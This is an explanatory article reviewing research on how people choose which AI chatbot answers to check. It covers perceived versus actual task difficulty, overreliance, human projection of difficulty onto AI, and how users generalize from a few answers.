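# Checking AI output by how hard the task seems, and the errors this misses

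## What it means to check AI answers by how hard the task seems

AI chatbots write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and users seldom have time to check everything. One natural way to choose what to check is by how hard the task seems. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to add up six repair bills and to analyze in detail whether a lease clause would hold up in court. The landlord has half an hour, which is enough to check only one answer. Checking the legal analysis looks like the better use of the time, because adding six numbers is easy and even lawyers disagree about leases. That choice is sound if chatbots tend to fail where people do. But if the chatbot left out a bill, the error will go unnoticed because nobody will check the sum. The choice also goes wrong if the legal analysis is so laborious to check that the landlord gives up after ten minutes and sends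 it off anyway.

People say they use other cues besides apparent difficulty to decide whether to check an AI answer. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people handle false statements by large language models (the systems behind chatbots), mentioned the stakes, their past experience, their own knowledge of the subject and intuition. One participant described checking more when a mistake would do more damage, when the answer looked illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it. That last reason is close to what many people mean by a hard question, so it is probably a judgment of difficulty too. Eleven percent of participants said they did not check at all.

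### Reliance and its errors

Verification, or checking, means any step a user takes to find out whether an AI answer is right, such as redoing a calculation or opening a case cited in a legal analysis. Reliance means acting on the answer. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and the two don't always match. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or may think highly of a system mainly because it agrees with them.

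Each answer the landlord receives is right or wrong, and the landlord accepts it or rejects it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort the possible outcomes this way:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

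Researchers often measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that users accept. A wrong answer that a user accepts and passes on is an uncaught error.

The table grades reliance by outcome, which the landlord does not know when deciding what to check. Fok and Weld (2023) object to the usual definition for this reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate in one case and as overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. They prefer to grade the user's strategy, calling reliance appropriate if the user accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI is likely to do better than the user would. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of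 the time, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Similarly, skipping the check on a simple sum could be a good policy even if it once let an error through. Experimenters still mostly grade by outcome, since they know which answers are wrong.

Percentages also need care because studies calculate them from different sets of cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. They failed to use correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), laypeople received hard medical questions with AI answers. Those who saw no extra information about the AI's uncertainty accepted about half of the wrong answers. Differences in the people and questions may explain much of the gap, but the 1.7%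 also excludes cases where teams accepted a wrong answer without first having a right one.

Researchers can calculate that figure only if people answer before they see the AI's advice. Most experiments use this design (20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed), partly because it shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The landlord, like most people who ask a chatbot a question, has no earlier answer to compare with the AI's.

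### Hard for people, hard-looking, and hard to check

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people. Classical test theory, the traditional statistics of exams, measures it by the share of people who answer correctly, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) recounts. That paper turns the measure round and counts failures. For a group $G$ of answerers and a task $t$,

$$\text{difficulty}(t, G) = \frac{\text{members of } G \text{ who get } t \text{ wrong}}{\text{all members of } G}$$

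so that a task on which three answerers in four fail has a difficulty of 0.75. The group in the paper consists of language models, and its text stresses that the result depends on who is in the group. If $G$ is a group of people instead, the formula gives human difficulty. The same problem has one difficulty for people and another for models, and nothing in the definition makes the two agree. A task is human-easy if most people get it right and human-hard if most get it wrong.

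Perceived difficulty is how hard a task seems to the person looking at it, and it can be a poor guide even to how hard the task is for humans. The best-known example is from Frederick (2005), *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. People who answered 10 cents estimated that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered correctly estimated 62%. Both estimates were considerably too high. People did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, which prompts more calculation and has no tempting wrong answer.

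The answer to the bat-and-ball problem also takes only seconds to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, then the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20 instead of the stated $1.10. A user who checks only what looks hard would skip this answer, although many people get the problem wrong.

How long a task takes to do is a poor guide to how long its answer takes to check. Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check.

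Like sudoku, the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used in their experiments are easier to check than to solve. Finding the way out takes a search, but if the AI draws its route, the user only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld note that this check works in only one direction, since a clear route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Other tasks lack this advantage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which had language models check their own and other models' solutions, found that the tasks fell into two clusters, and its explanation is that for some tasks checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

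The effort needed to check an answer can also vary within a single task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models yield to users who push wrong answers, treats the difficulty of checking as a property of the particular claim. For a logic puzzle, it measures this difficulty by the smallest number of clues that together contradict the claim, so one wrong answer may require very few clues to refute while another wrong answer to the same puzzle requires many. The landlord's legal analysis is similar. A single search will show if it cites a court case that does not exist, but if it misreads a real case, somebody has to read and understand that case to find the error. If courts have not settled the question, there may be no fact for the landlord to look up.

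### Four links

The worry about checking by apparent difficulty is that it lets through mistakes on tasks that look easy. For this to be a real problem, four things have to hold:

1. People expect AI to do better on tasks they find easy.
2. They check the answers to those tasks less.
3. The model errs on those tasks often enough to matter.
4. The errors therefore go uncaught.

Each of these needs its own evidence, because high expectations and less checking can occur separately. The landlord may feel sure of the sum and check it anyway because it takes a minute, or may skip the check out of haste, with no particular view about what chatbots do well.

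Experiments on users cannot show whether a model makes errors on tasks that look easy. Many researchers describe AI ability as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to people. If they are right, how hard a task seems does not show whether a model will fail at it. That still leaves open how often a given model fails on the easy tasks people actually bring to it. If a chatbot got only one simple sum in ten million wrong, it would be sensible not to check its sums. The error rate also differs between models, so an old measurement may be a poor guide to the model now in use.

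An error that nobody checked for can still come to light, for example when a total doesn't match a bank statement. Checking can also fail to catch an error. Somebody who believes that the ball costs 10 cents, and who checks a chatbot's "10 cents" by solving the problem again, will probably confirm it. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got half of them right.

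### What the experiments measure

Researchers study reactions to AI errors through several different measures. Four of them come up repeatedly:

- willingness to use a tool, for instance how much people will pay for access to it;
- belief in its accuracy, which people report or express as a prediction;
- acceptance of wrong answers, i.e. overreliance;
- logged checking, where software records whether people open a source or run a search.

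People's beliefs about a tool's accuracy are evidence of what they expect, logs of their checking are evidence of what they check, and their acceptance of wrong answers is evidence of what goes uncaught. Their willingness to use the tool does not correspond neatly to any of the four links. For example, someone might pay less for a tool after seeing it fail, but still accept whatever it produces once they have bought it.

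The measures can give different results within a single experiment. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. A questionnaire on how much participants expected AI to help them, completed before and after, did show a significant difference between the two groups. Its items, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", capture belief in accuracy only loosely. The bids alone suggest that people mind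 failures on easy tasks no more than failures on hard ones, while the questionnaire suggests that they may mind them somewhat more. Neither measure shows whether these people would have checked the tool's work or accepted a faulty diagram.

In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the group that agreed with the AI most was not the group that checked its answers least. They gave 192 people eight medical questions each, with AI answers of which half were wrong, and logged every link that participants opened and every search they ran. People who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty agreed with it on 67% of questions, opened links on 56% and searched the web on 34%. Those who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, and did not check significantly less. Those who saw an uncertainty score on each step of the AI's reasoning agreed with it on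 67%, but opened links on only about 32% and searched the web on 25%. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that recorded only agreement and confidence would have missed the fall in checking.

What people say about their own checking is only indirect evidence of what they do. The 11% who told researchers that they never check were describing their habits, and a log might show that people check more or less often than they say.

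### Rival accounts of the user

Researchers disagree about how users decide which AI answers to trust and which to check. One view is that people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for AI too, a habit the economists Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. Another is that people generalize too readily, so after a few good answers they trust a model on tasks where it has not yet shown any ability. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and are most likely to skip a check that takes a lot of effort and promises little benefit. Anthis and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility, that users can learn where a tool fails even if its failures are nothing like a human's, much as people rely on calculators without expecting them to hold a conversation.

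## The view that people expect AI to find hard what they find hard

When people judge one another, mistakes on easy tasks count heavily. A bookkeeper who gets a simple sum wrong loses more of a client's confidence than one who misreads an obscure tax rule. That is usually fair, because someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do harder ones either. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI the same way, although an AI's failures may follow a different pattern. They call this human projection. If they are right, users expect the fewest errors on the tasks that people find easiest. This is the first of the four links that the worry about uncaught errors depends on.

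### One scale of ability

Dreyfuss and Raux start from a model of how an observer learns how good somebody is. The performer has a single level of ability, $\theta$, which the observer does not know. Each task has a level of difficulty, $\delta$, which the observer does know. The chance of success, $p(\theta, \delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also needs an assumption about how strong and weak performers differ. For a stronger performer $\theta'$ and a weaker one $\theta$, and for a harder task $\delta'$ and an easier one $\delta$,

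$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}$$

The first inequality means that the strong performer's lead in success rates, taken as a ratio, is largest on hard tasks, so a success there is good evidence of high ability. The second means that a strong performer's failures are rarest, compared with a weak performer's, on easy tasks, so a failure there is good evidence of low ability. (The paper prints the second inequality the other way round, but its predictions need this direction, and so do the standard statistical models of exam performance that it draws on.)

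As an invented example, suppose a strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 60% and 20%. The observer starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one result. If the agent fails an easy task, the chance it is strong becomes $0.05/(0.05+0.40)$, or 11%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Result | How often a strong agent does this | How often a weak agent does this | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
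|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% | 45% |
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% | 26% |
| Fails a hard task | 30% | 80% | 27% | 34% |
| Passes an easy task | 95% | 60% | 61% | 51% |
| Passes a hard task | 70% | 20% | 78% | 59% |

Because the observer learns about one general ability, a single result changes expectations for every task. When the agent passes a hard task, its expected success on easy tasks also rises, from 78% to 87%. Strong and weak agents both do better on easy tasks, so an observer who is unsure which kind this agent is must expect the same of it. Evidence can make the observer very pessimistic about the agent, but it can't make easy tasks look riskier than hard ones. A chatbot user who reasons this way and checks wherever an error seems most likely will therefore always check the answers to hard tasks first.

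For people this model works fairly well, and the designers of school tests rely on versions of it. The trouble comes from what the observer takes difficulty to be. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people know how hard a task is for humans, $\delta^H$, but have only a partial idea of how hard it is for AI, $\delta^A$, and that they judge it to be

$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

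where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Take a problem that 80% of people fail and an AI fails 20% of the time. Somebody with a $\lambda$ of 1 would treat it as an 80% problem for the AI, and somebody with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would treat it as a 50% problem.

The formula comes from a simple model of how people judge an AI with limited information. They start with a guess based on how hard the task is for humans, then adjust it using what they know about the AI. The vaguer that knowledge is, the less they adjust. A typical user knows very little about how a given system works, so starting from human difficulty could be entirely rational, and Dreyfuss and Raux therefore do not call projection a bias. An observer who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the mistake but might need many more observations to learn anything useful.

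In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, which is roughly this model's assumption of a single ability. They still expected this after seeing evidence against it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) concerns choices instead of difficulty. Its participants assumed that AI would choose as they would, nearly as strongly as they assumed this of other people. But their average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people than for AI.

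### Predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection of difficulty, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor guide to what an AI could do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems, covering fourth grade to the end of high school, from a school test called the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study. To measure how hard the problems were for humans, they had about 40 adults recruited through the platform Prolific attempt each one. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 attempted each problem once.

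ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. Unlike people, it missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult solved. How hard people found a problem explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

The researchers then asked 222 people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen participant had solved a given problem, and asked 911 others the same about ChatGPT. They did not mention ChatGPT to the first group, human test-takers to the second, or difficulty to either. Participants tried ten problems and gave an estimate for each, with a small bonus for accuracy. Estimates for people fell by 0.65 percentage points for each additional point of difficulty, and estimates for ChatGPT fell by 0.32. So if ten more adults in a hundred failed one problem than another, participants thought ChatGPT was about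 three percentage points less likely to solve the harder one, although ChatGPT's actual results hardly changed.

Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They therefore expected about three and a half times as many errors on the hardest problems, but the actual error rate was close to a fifth on both. A user who divided checking time in proportion to the expected error rates would spend less than a third as long on each of the easiest problems as on each of the hardest.

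The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people. Participants may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought it was so good at mathematics that it would have little trouble even with hard problems (43% of all estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%). Dreyfuss and Raux tried to separate these explanations by looking at the most optimistic tenth of the people who made predictions about humans. Their slope was -0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, which suggests that a high opinion of ChatGPT's ability accounts for some of the difference. The comparison is rough, because selecting people who gave high estimates tends to flatten the slope by itself. Estimates for easy problems can't exceed 100%, so the high estimates must come partly from the hard ones.

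Another possible reason for the slope is that participants who couldn't solve a problem had little idea what to expect of anyone else, so they gave a middling estimate. The slope would then overstate how much people expect AI to share their difficulties. This might matter little for checking, because either way they would be less sure of the AI's answers to hard problems.

The second part of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the model predicts, a success on a hard problem raised estimates more than a success on an easy one. The fitted effect was about 13 percentage points over the gap in difficulty between the two sets of problems. Failures on easy problems lowered estimates more than failures on hard ones, also as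 predicted, though this effect was only about 5 points.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest two reasons for the weaker result on failures. People may see less of a difference between easy and hard failures than between easy and hard successes. Or they may also compare problems directly, so a failure on an easy problem would not seem very relevant to a hard one. Either way, the experiment supports the claim about impressive successes better than the claim about embarrassing mistakes. If the same holds for ordinary users, a good answer to a hard question may shape their trust more than a silly error does.

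### Using AI for everything or nothing

A user who thinks of AI as having one level of ability will find it hard to settle on using it for some tasks and not others. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this result for a firm that has human-easy and human-hard tasks, knows how well people do at both, and can learn about the AI only by using it. In their experiment based on this theory, people succeeded at 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded at 66% of each. With ten tasks of each kind, giving people the easy tasks and the AI the hard ones is best, with 14.4 expected successes, compared with 13.2 if the AI does all the tasks and 10.1 if people do.

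Suppose the firm begins with the best plan and fully projects human difficulty onto the AI:

1. It sees the AI succeed at 66% of the hard tasks, far above the human 23%, and concludes that the AI has more ability than people do.
2. On a single scale, more ability means better results on everything. The firm therefore expects the AI to beat 78% on the easy tasks and hands those over as well.
3. The AI then succeeds at only 66% of the easy tasks. No single level of ability fits both results, so the firm settles on whichever level fits best.
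4. If that level is still above the human one, the firm keeps using the AI for everything. If it is below, the firm stops using the AI altogether.

A firm that stops using the AI sees no further results that could correct its low opinion, while a firm that uses it for everything sees plenty of results but explains them with the wrong model. In both cases the firm makes the best choice given its belief, and holds the belief that best fits the results of that choice. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using AI for only one kind of task is never such an equilibrium, even when it would be the most profitable choice. Using AI for nothing is always an equilibrium, and using it for everything is one if the AI's two success rates are high enough taken together. They also find that when an AI improves over time, a projecting firm adopts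 it too late and then uses it for too much.

The theorem describes an extreme case, since it assumes $\lambda = 1$. To see how people behave with real feedback, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 mathematics problems, 30 human-easy and 30 human-hard, with coloured borders marking the two kinds. For each problem, participants picked a human or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they made a single decision with larger stakes about whether to use people or the AI for ten more problems of each kind. The researchers chose the success rates to make overuse of the AI likely.

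They also varied how humanlike the AI seemed. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo, typed out its sample answer in front of them and was described in the active voice throughout the instructions. The other group worked with a "black box" and read instructions that avoided any human reference. Dreyfuss and Raux expected more projection with Morgan, because earlier research had found that people treat machines more like people when the machines have humanlike features.

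| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones (the best plan) | 55% | 73% |

The humanlike presentation roughly doubled the share of participants who used the AI for everything. Doing so hurt their results only on the easy problems, where they could expect the AI to make 3.4 errors in ten and a person to make 2.2. Participants' beliefs also fit this explanation. Those who expected Morgan to do well on one kind of problem tended to expect it to do well on the other, while the black-box group's two expectations were unrelated by the end of the experiment.

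The black-box wording also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, which could have made them less willing to use it for reasons unrelated to projection. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for initial beliefs, the difference in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points. But the groups are small, and these figures come from a second attempt. A first sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but no increase in the share choosing the best plan. The researchers concluded that participants had misjudged how hard the two sets of problems were for humans, so they described the sets to the second sample as grade-school and high-school level. That explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the first results.

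The evidence fits the strict form of the theory less well. If everybody had projected fully, nobody would have settled on the best plan, yet more than half of the participants chose it even when the AI was Morgan. Most of them seem to have noticed that the AI was better for one kind of problem and worse for the other. This was unusually easy to notice because every problem had a coloured label and every choice was followed by a verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease and some repair bills gets no such labels or verdicts.

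### Mistakes that no person would make

People may project more than difficulty onto AI. A chatbot can misunderstand a question in a way that no person would, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested how parents react to that. They used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting site created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a stock of prepared questions whose answers people have vetted, so it typically fails by giving a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could misunderstand the question in the first way.

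The researchers chose five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, users had asked for the same thing and got answers that other parents rated about equally useless, but parents had judged one misunderstanding much more likely than the other to come from a reasonable human. The experiment had 905 participants, all parents or expecting to be. They read three conversations in which Dewey did well, then two in which it failed. One group saw the more reasonable failures and the other saw the less reasonable ones.

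Estimates of Dewey's accuracy dropped in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger after the unreasonable failures. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen the unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. This last difference is statistically significant, but it is only about 15 people against 6. The participants were also paid survey-takers who resembled the site's audience, so visitors with a pressing question might have been more patient.

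Under the ability model, these parents overreacted, because an odd misunderstanding is not much evidence about a system that judges similarity in its own way and usually gives useful answers. The odd mistakes put participants off most, but they were also the safer ones. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice at once and look elsewhere, but is more likely to miss a plausible misunderstanding.

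In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux draws a lesson for training from this experiment. Human raters currently score mostly the quality of an AI's answers. Raux suggests also giving weight to what people would infer from a mistake, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. An AI trained this way might make fewer errors on tasks that look easy. This would help people who check the answers that look hard, since those answers would contain a larger share of the remaining errors. But the remaining errors might also be harder to recognize when checked.

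### Noticing an easy error

Researchers saw this reaction to easy mistakes well before today's chatbots. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid had erred on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than people whose aid had erred only on difficult ones. This underreliance where they most needed help hurt their overall performance. It looks very much like the inference in the ability model, with people taking a failure on an easy task as a sign of poor ability on hard tasks.

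Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, found something similar with a simulated AI. Their 300 participants judged its labels for shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as rectangles and cats, and others were unfamiliar, such as invented shapes and the markhor, an animal few people know. Participants never learned whether a label was right. When the AI began to mislabel the familiar items, people also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones. They were using the answers they could judge to estimate the quality of those they couldn't. Pareek and colleagues point out that this works only if the AI's accuracy is similar on both. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, however, the bids did not show that easy errors do more damage than other errors.

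Errors on easy items can also hurt a system's reputation simply because people notice them. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed participants 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. Ten sentences were easy, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood. Ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible because they would suit either product. Three groups of 45 people each saw eight wrong labels, so true accuracy was 73% in every group. The wrong labels were all on easy sentences for one group, difficult sentences for another, and impossible sentences for the third.

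| Where the eight wrong labels were | Accuracy as participants estimated it | Agreement with the labels on those ten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 67% |

In each set of ten sentences with errors, only two labels were right. Someone who judged every label correctly would agree with 20% of them, and participants came close to this on the easy sentences, where they caught nearly all the errors. They must have accepted at least 47% of the wrong labels on the difficult sentences and at least 58% on the impossible ones. Some explained that they had accepted the label when in doubt. Participants may therefore have given the system with easy errors a lower estimate just because they counted more errors, without inferring anything about its ability. They also attributed the wrong labels to the same things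 that had made the sentences difficult for them, which is closer to projection, although nobody had told them whether a machine or a person had assigned the labels.

In this experiment, overreliance was highest on the hard items. This is consistent with the worry about easy tasks, because the instructions made everyone read and judge every label. People seem to be good at spotting errors in easy answers when they do look at them.

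### From expecting errors to checking for them

None of these experiments let participants choose whether to check. Dreyfuss and Raux measured predictions, decisions to delegate and use of a chatbot, and Papenmeier and colleagues required a judgment on every item. The evidence that people expect fewer errors on human-easy tasks is strong, at least for school mathematics, but whether they check those tasks less also depends on things such as how long the check takes. Suppose a user, like participants in the mathematics experiment, expects a 10% chance of error on an easy answer and 35% on a hard one. If an easy answer takes one minute to check and a hard one takes ten, the user can expect ten minutes of checking to find one error among easy answers but only 0.35 among hard ones. This user should start with the easy answers, provided the errors are equally serious, despite projecting human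 difficulty onto the AI. Projection leads people to skip easy answers only if they pay more attention to where errors seem likely than to how quickly they could find them, or if hard answers take no longer to check.

Dreyfuss and Raux say their results for ChatGPT 3.5 are not meant to describe newer models, and a user of a current model may reasonably expect it to get all of those school problems right. But humans and AI still find different tasks hard. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that recent models were perfect at adding small numbers but weak at counting zeros, which is usually considered less demanding. Users could project human difficulty onto AI as strongly as before, but this would do less harm if models made fewer errors on tasks that people find easy.

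## The view that a few good answers lead people to trust a model too widely

Suppose a chatbot explains a lease clause well to a landlord, and a lawyer friend confirms the explanation. The landlord then has to guess how well the chatbot will answer questions about other leases, tax or repair bills. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied guesses of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They argue that people generalize from one answer to another in consistent ways, but that language models don't succeed and fail in the pattern people expect. A few good answers can therefore lead people to use a model for questions it gets wrong.

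### The human generalization function

Vafa and colleagues use the name "human generalization function" for the link between what people see a model do and what they expect of it next. They write it as

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

where $f$ is a model, $x'$ is a question that somebody has seen it answer, and $x$ is a different question. The value of $b$, between 0 and 1, is how likely that person now thinks the model is to answer $x$ correctly. The function describes what people infer, whether or not the inference is sensible.

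People choose what to ask a model partly by what they believe it can do, so a better model may attract questions that it can't answer. Benchmarks don't capture this effect because they give every model the same questions.

Vafa and colleagues give an example from mathematics. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can't do any other mathematics. A second model is equally good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose each model's user has ten questions of each kind. The first user works out that the model can only do arithmetic, gives it those ten questions, and gets ten right answers. The second user sees the model handle multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all thirty questions. It gets twenty right, so its accuracy is 67%, compared with 100% for the first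 model, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

The second user still has twice as many right answers as the first. The ten wrong answers leave this user worse off than the first only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The example also assumes that the user doesn't check the calculus.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one can do everything the other can, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. It doesn't establish how often real users cause such a reversal, because that depends on how they generalize.

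### What people infer from one answer

The researchers asked people on Prolific to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered another question and whether it was right, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that developers use to test language models, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another.

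For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. This is hard to explain with the ability model, which treats every result as evidence about one general ability, so that each result should shift every expectation at least slightly. People seem to first judge whether the two questions are related. Seeing a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change what they expect on basic arithmetic.

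Unchanged estimates show little about how people generalize, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. They then tested how well several systems could predict a change of belief from the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a system rates a random pair that changed people's beliefs as more likely to do so than a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

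BERT reached 0.81. The simplest baseline, which used only whether the first answer was right, reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. So people's inferences depend on the content of the questions in a fairly regular way. The 0.81 may be somewhat inflated, because the test pairs came from the two extremes of BERT's own earlier predictions. GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, reached only 0.64, so a model that can answer many questions may still be poor at predicting what people will conclude from its answers.

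Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. When the researchers applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One of their examples suggests that difficulty matters too. If a model got a basic question about colour right, people would be little more confident in it on a complex chemistry question, but if it got the colour question wrong, they would be more doubtful. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difficulty of a question mattered more after successes than after failures. This is compatible with the BERT result, which concerns how often beliefs change rather than how much difficulty affects the change.

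A smaller survey compared generalizing about models with generalizing about people, using only high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate for humans, both when they were confident that the next answer would be right and when they were confident that it would be wrong. Since participants couldn't tell the two apart, they can't have reasoned differently about them. The same reasoning worked better for people, at least on these two kinds of question.

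### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people's beliefs fit best. They scored each belief with a weighted accuracy,

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will. Someone who gives the model an 80% chance scores 0.8 if it is right and $0.2\alpha$ if it is wrong. A high $\alpha$ therefore puts more weight on having doubted the wrong answers. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that results fall between 0 and 1.

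The weight also determines how confident someone should be before using the model. Complete trust ($b = 1$) scores 1 when the model is right and nothing when it is wrong. Complete distrust ($b = 0$) scores $\alpha$ when the model is wrong and nothing when it is right. If the model's real chance of being right is $q$, trust has an expected score of $q$ and distrust has one of $\alpha(1-q)$. Trust does at least as well when

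$$q \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 1 the threshold is 50%, which might suit someone looking for a film to watch. With an $\alpha$ of 99 it is 99%, which might suit someone asking about a drug dose. These are the scores for the largest and smallest of the eight models whose names are best known, along with Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter model:

| Confidence required | $\alpha$ | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Alpaca (7B) |
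|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The setup of their comparison suggests that this happens because GPT-4 gets more questions right, so the first answer people see is more often a good one. That raises their expectations for the next question, even when GPT-4 gets that one wrong.

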